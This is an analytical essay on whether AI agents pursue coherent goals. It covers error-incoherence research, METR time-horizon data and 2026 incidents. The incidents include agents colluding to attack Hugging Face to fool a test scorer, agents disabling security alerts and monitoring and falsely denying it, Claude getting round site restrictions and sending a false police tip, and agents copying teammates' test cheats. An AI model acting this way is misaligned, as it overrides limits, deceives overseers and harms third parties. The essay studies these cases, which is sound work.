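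An equivalent test for preferences would give an agent a real budget and some discretion, without mentioning its preferences or promising a reward. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest models because of cost, so such tests should include stronger ones. Slama and colleagues also suggest intervening on a model's internal activity. If changing a preference in this way also changed the model's refusals, that would be evidence that the preference causes them. So far researchers have found only a correlation.

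## Whether more capable systems act more consistently

A single ranking usually fitted the stated choices of larger models better, though the fit didn't improve steadily on every test. But choosing between two outcomes takes one step, while forecasts about advanced AI are mostly about long courses of action. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable agents to become more consistent in what they do, because inconsistency wastes resources. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He pointed out that humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet and still sabotage their own plans. He also thought that acting only to serve one goal is a very tight constraint, and that complex systems are harder to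 constrain than simple ones.

The two views predict different kinds of failure. A consistent system with a slightly wrong goal could pursue it skilfully, and might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with what we wanted. An inconsistent system would fail in scattered ways that people would probably notice early.

### Ranking animals, people and organisations

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory with a small survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each saw the entries in a random order. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

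The rankers were acquaintances of Sohl-Dickstein with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A utility function can explain a simple organism's behaviour well just because there is little to explain. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to summarise, but an oak with a lever that releases water won't pull it in a drought. A rat might learn to pull the lever, yet seem less coherent because it does so many other things.

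The result for organisations could also come from how people choose examples. A company can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither probably won't be chosen. Among well-known companies, the cleverer ones would then tend to be less single-minded, even if the two qualities were unrelated among companies in general.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that less coherent systems can still be more effective. If a system's abilities grew tenfold while the share it applied consistently fell by half, it would get five times as much done. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how AI will develop, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot.

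### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced people's impressions with a measurement. They had models attempt the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

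Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 30 times, and its code passes a certain test in 24 of them. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.8 and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They add up to 0.2, which is the failure rate, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. If the code passed a second test only three times, the squared bias for that test would be 0.81, the variance 0.09 and error-incoherence 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For a set of tests, it is the total variance divided by the total error, which for these two tests is 0.25/1.1, about 0.23.

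The researchers used this version for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. For multiple-choice questions, they usually asked the leading models to give each option a probability, then measured bias and variance with a formula suited to probabilities. These questions came from GPQA, a test of advanced science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also used questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, taking at least 30 samples per question. For each GPQA and MMLU question, they used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set.

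### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer or took more actions to answer. This held for every kind of task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

Model size had a less uniform effect. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

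This happened because bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Suppose a larger model reduces the squared bias on hard questions from 0.4 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.2 to 0.1. Its error drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and its answers vary less, but error-incoherence rises from a third to a half.

The pattern was similar for Qwen3 on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper emphasised the cases where larger models did worse, noting that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The objection is fair. The results count against the idea that scale reliably makes errors more consistent, but they don't support a general trend in the other direction.

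The researchers found that averaging up to 32 attempts by o4-mini on GPQA reduced error-incoherence, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging four independent attempts divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged, so if a model's squared bias and variance were both 0.1, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with others, but it may be able to correct its mistakes in other ways.

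### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a toy system with an explicit objective. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, and trained small networks similar to language models to predict its steps. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with each step based on the network's own predictions.

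Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If advanced AI were like this, it would be more likely to pursue the right goal unreliably than to be skilled at pursuing a wrong one.

The analogy is loose for two reasons. The networks always chose their most likely prediction, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. They were also trained on demonstrations of a single objective, whereas the question about advanced AI is what a system learns when several goals fit its training, as in CoinRun.

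### A nearly perfect model can score as incoherent

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails. The same critic imagined a model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Its total error is 0.001001, so its error-incoherence is 0.001/0.001001, or about 0.999. A coding agent that passes a test 999 times out of 1,000 has almost exactly these figures. A broken model that always answers "A" scores 0, which is the most consistent score possible.

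One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the first model would still be much better than one whose errors were mostly bias, because its copies wouldn't all work towards the same unwanted result when they did something their developers hadn't trained them to do. They added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to change how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth finding out which kind will remain.

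The reply justifies using the ratio to describe failures, but a forecaster also needs to know how often a model fails. Bias also often reflects only a lack of ability, although the reply treats it as evidence that the model is pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that has never seen a programming language may fail every test in it, and its error-incoherence would be 0 even if it was trying its hardest to pass.

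### Whether long reasoning causes inconsistency

Models reason for longer about harder questions, and anyone's mistakes are likely to vary more on questions they find hard. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

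This answers the objection that the longer attempts were on harder questions, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. Another critic suggested that, in many questions, a short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and could appear in any system that answered them.

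Length could also be a symptom of a mistake rather than the cause. If a coding agent misreads an error message, it may take 20 extra steps and end up with a different result each time. This explanation fits another of the paper's results, that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every leading model except Sonnet 4. So length helps predict that a particular attempt has gone wrong, but making a model think for longer doesn't seem to cause the problem.

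### Exam answers and goals

Most of the paper's measurements are of variation in answers, which is evidence of what a system knows but little evidence of its goals. For example, a student who guesses differently each time on a hard chemistry question may still have wanted to be a doctor for ten years. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they record a model's answers about what it would do.

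The measure can detect a wrong goal only when pursuing that goal causes errors. An agent that ran past the coin to the end wall on every attempt at a CoinRun level would have low error-incoherence, because it would fail the same way each time. But in the original levels, where the coin was next to the wall, there would have been almost no error to divide into bias and variance. A system that behaved well during tests and pursued a different goal afterwards would be equally hard to detect. The paper's author replied that such a system is biased, since it consistently brings about an unwanted outcome. That is true, but researchers could measure the bias only in situations where the system acted on that goal.

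Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. They also expect bias to dominate in very capable systems if developers reward the wrong thing, because the systems would then learn that thing reliably.

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications. They revised the paper and the post to make clear that they had measured only the make-up of errors. They still hold that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. In the revised post, they call their results a piece of evidence that failures "may look more like industrial accidents than coherent pursuit" of unintended goals. The evidence is reasonable for failures at difficult tasks with known answers,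 but much weaker for what an agent will do when it can choose between goals.

### Tasks that would take a person a week

If capable systems were becoming less consistent overall, we would expect them to struggle with long tasks, where one part of the work has to fit with the next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on many of the tasks and estimates the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. Length here means the time a person needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

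For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one long task.

GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives estimates of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

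A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much more reliable this makes the agents. Suppose a task consists of steps that each take a person ten minutes, and the agent fails if it leaves a single mistake uncorrected. To succeed half the time at a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it can have about a 5% chance of making such a mistake at each step. For a 40-hour task, which has 240 steps, the chance can be only about 0.3%.

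Real failures are less evenly spread. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence across all the tasks would be only about 0.17. Most of its failures would then be on tasks it always failed, probably because it lacked some skill they required. Hägele and colleagues scored individual tests within each task, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but failures on long tasks evidently need not be mostly random.

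The exact time horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to test the model properly. The latest update added much longer tasks. The trend is less uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

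Agents also do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

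Even so, the growth in task length is strong evidence against the hot mess theory as a general claim about behaviour, at least for well-specified software work. It is compatible with the narrower finding about errors, since an agent can fail less often while its remaining failures become more varied.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent that finishes a week's work has kept to a goal that someone else gave it. It can refer to its instructions throughout, and if it runs its own code, it can often see when it has gone wrong. Its success shows that it can organise a long series of actions around a goal, but not that it would have pursued that goal, or any other, without being asked.

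Suppose an agent spends a week making a program faster, and its user then asks it to undo the changes because they made the code too hard to read. We would have reason to attribute to the agent a lasting desire for fast programs if it secretly kept some of the changes, but not if it undid them as thoroughly as it made them. METR's tasks can't distinguish these two kinds of agent, because the assigned goal doesn't change during a task.

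One could say the obedient agent also has a stable goal, to do what its user asks. That description would predict its behaviour well in both weeks, but only for someone who knew what the user would ask. Even if the agent had no goal that outlasted the task, it could work just as persistently towards a harmful goal if a user assigned it one or if it misunderstood a harmless request.

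## Explaining by motive what AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies had to explain why some of their agents had done things nobody asked for. They and outside investigators mostly used the intentional stance, working out what the agents wanted and believed. Unlike the experiments described so far, most of these events happened in situations that nobody had designed to reveal a motive.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

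In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got in any other way, but perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

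According to early reports, such as one in The Decoder, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool the scorer. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

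One reason to accept this is that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would search their transcripts to see how they got the code. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the code. If we knew only that they wanted to pass, we would have expected them to submit it and stop. The false belief explains why they instead spent days looking for ways to make it seem that they had obtained the code honestly. This work made up most of the activity on their message board from the evening of 9 July until the attack.

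The agents' written reasoning is less clear. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it picked one main reason for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or transcripts. METR found these motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the transcripts for something other than a solution. The two explanations are:

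- The agent wants to pass, and believes that Hugging Face holds information about the scorer.
- The agent wants to pass, and believes that Hugging Face holds a solution it can copy.

Both explanations attribute the same desire to the agents, so they predict mostly the same behaviour. Their predictions differ for an agent that is sure its task has no solution, because such an agent would have no reason to look for one. Many of the agents were sure of this and joined anyway, which favours the scorer explanation. A direct test would let such agents open either a file about the scorer or a file of solutions, but not both.

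Some agents may have been following orders or helping one another. Of the 100 agents, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. The investigation's terms didn't allow METR to look into this.

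Many agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information, for example about the scorer. They may have cared about the others' scores, or they may have thought they had already failed and had nothing to lose. One volunteer wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It still had a large computing budget but expected the scorer to disqualify it.

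Another agent, which still expected to pass, cancelled its experiment. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its attempt in more than 20%. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, the experiment would add at most 0.05 to the agent's expected score and subtract at least 0.2. Both decisions fit an agent that puts its own score first and helps others when doing so barely lowers that score. METR saw stronger concern for peers in other cases. The best evidence for such concern would be an agent that knowingly gave up a good chance of passing to help its peers.

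The intentional stance led to one clearly wrong prediction, that agents expecting the scorer to read their transcripts would try to hide their reasoning as well as their actions. These agents didn't seem interested in hiding their reasoning. METR suggests that training may be responsible, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, and agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. This is an explanation from the design stance. Stich argued that an observer has to learn which mistakes people make, and the same is true of AI agents.

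The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the 100 agents' labels and didn't check them in detail. This OpenAI model also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But he wrote afterwards that researchers lack good ways to understand the aims of AI "swarms". There is therefore good evidence for the general motive of passing the test, but the percentages for each reason are rough.

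### Instructions taken as permission

In October, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems it uses to watch for misbehaviour. Both were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI didn't count the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. One agent, while working on a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. The other agent was migrating a program and removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

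We could explain the missing alerts in two ways:

- The agent wants to do the repair as instructed, and believes that the ban on messages covers alerts.
- The agent wants to work unobserved, and believes that the ban gives it an excuse.

Researchers could separate these two explanations by repeating the task with an extra kind of alert unrelated to oversight, such as a notice that a backup has finished. An agent that had misread the ban would turn off both kinds, while one that wanted to work unobserved would have a reason to turn off only the security alerts.

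The false denial also has two explanations. The agent may have wanted to answer truthfully but wrongly believed the monitoring was still there, or it may have known the monitoring was gone and wanted to conceal this. Researchers could show the agent a list of its own changes and ask again. If the denial was a mistake, the agent should correct itself. If it also denied removing harmless features, it would seem to want to avoid blame in general rather than specifically to escape monitoring.

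OpenAI said the behaviour had no "satisfying explanation" but could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents continued their tasks when they should have stopped. OpenAI's earlier post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), suggests that agents may also break limits because they forget instructions. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks was worse at remembering instructions late in a run, and that training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. But forgetting doesn't explain the October cases well. Both agents had thought about the monitoring, and the one that turned off the alerts had remembered an old instruction and applied it too widely.

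### Working around restrictions instead of stopping

Anthropic also published a report in October, about unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) mentions models that got hold of data for which the owner charged a fee. Again there are two explanations:

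- Claude wants the data, and believes that it may use anything it can reach.
- Claude wants the data and knows that the owner objects, but cares more about finishing its task.

A clear notice from the owner would help to show whether Claude had misunderstood what it was allowed to do or was putting the task first. If it had misunderstood, it should stop on reading the notice. If it was putting the task first, it would look for another way to get the data.

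The false tip in Bot Mutiny's headline is harder to explain. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the police a made-up sighting. Its instructions banned several things, including purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. Claude may have believed that nobody would read the tip, or it may have realised that the police would read it but given this too little weight.

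An earlier incident shows how a change of belief can help answer such questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in some security tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. During these tests, one Anthropic model attacked a real company's system. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this model realised it had reached an account unconnected with the exercise and stopped its attack. This suggests that a false belief caused at least part of what it did.

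The agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they had gone beyond their task. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Correcting their beliefs about what OpenAI had authorised would probably not have stopped them.

### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Experimenters can rerun a situation with one detail changed, which investigators of a real incident can rarely do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. He fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent got a programming task with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to write code that special-cased the tests, and to report the problem if the agent couldn't complete the task.

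Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Either of these explanations could account for the difference:

- The agent wanted to pass all along, and now believes that cheating is allowed.
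- The agent now cares more about passing, or less about the rule, than it did before.

Beliefs about what was allowed affected whether agents cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even without seeing an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after merely reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

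But these beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway. If the agents had only been waiting for permission, both rates should have fallen to about the rate for agents working alone.

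This still doesn't show that the agents' goals changed. Vaid offers a second explanation for the copying, which is that an agent can learn how to pass from a rejected cheat. The agents could also run the visible tests themselves and see that the method worked, whatever its label. But knowing a method had a smaller effect by itself. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

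A changed goal should also last. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. But when fresh agents took over the new problem with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. So most of the effect was confined to the conversation in which the agent had seen the cheat. In that conversation, the agent could still read that the system had accepted a cheat, so its beliefs might explain the effect without any change in its goals.

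In a better test, researchers would tell the agent before it started the new problem that the acceptance had been a mistake. If the rate then fell from 70% to about 32%, a belief about permission would explain the carry-over. If it stayed high, a changed goal or a new habit would be more likely. None of the 17 experiments combined these steps.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It had the same evidence as other models about what the system would accept, so it probably gave the rule more weight. Models can therefore differ in their priorities even if seeing a cheat changes only their beliefs.

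### How long the goals had to last

None of these explanations requires a stable utility function. Passing a test, finishing a repair and getting data are all goals that can end with the task. The agent that called off its experiment weighed probabilities as an expected utility maximiser would, but it needed utilities only for passing and failing that one test. An agent that sacrificed its own attempt for others would need a goal that outlasted its own run, but that goal could still end with the test they were all taking.

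If an agent wanted to work unobserved, we would expect that desire to carry over to other tasks. It would still be one lasting preference, not a complete ranking of outcomes. To support this explanation, researchers would have to find the same model avoiding oversight in unrelated tasks, including ones where monitoring didn't hinder the task. OpenAI is developing tests for this tendency, according to ABC News.

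Anthropic made a similar distinction in its risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't believe that the model had the kind of "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks it was assessing, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Goals limited to a task can still lead to serious damage, since hundreds of agents kept attacking Hugging Face, apparently just to pass one test.
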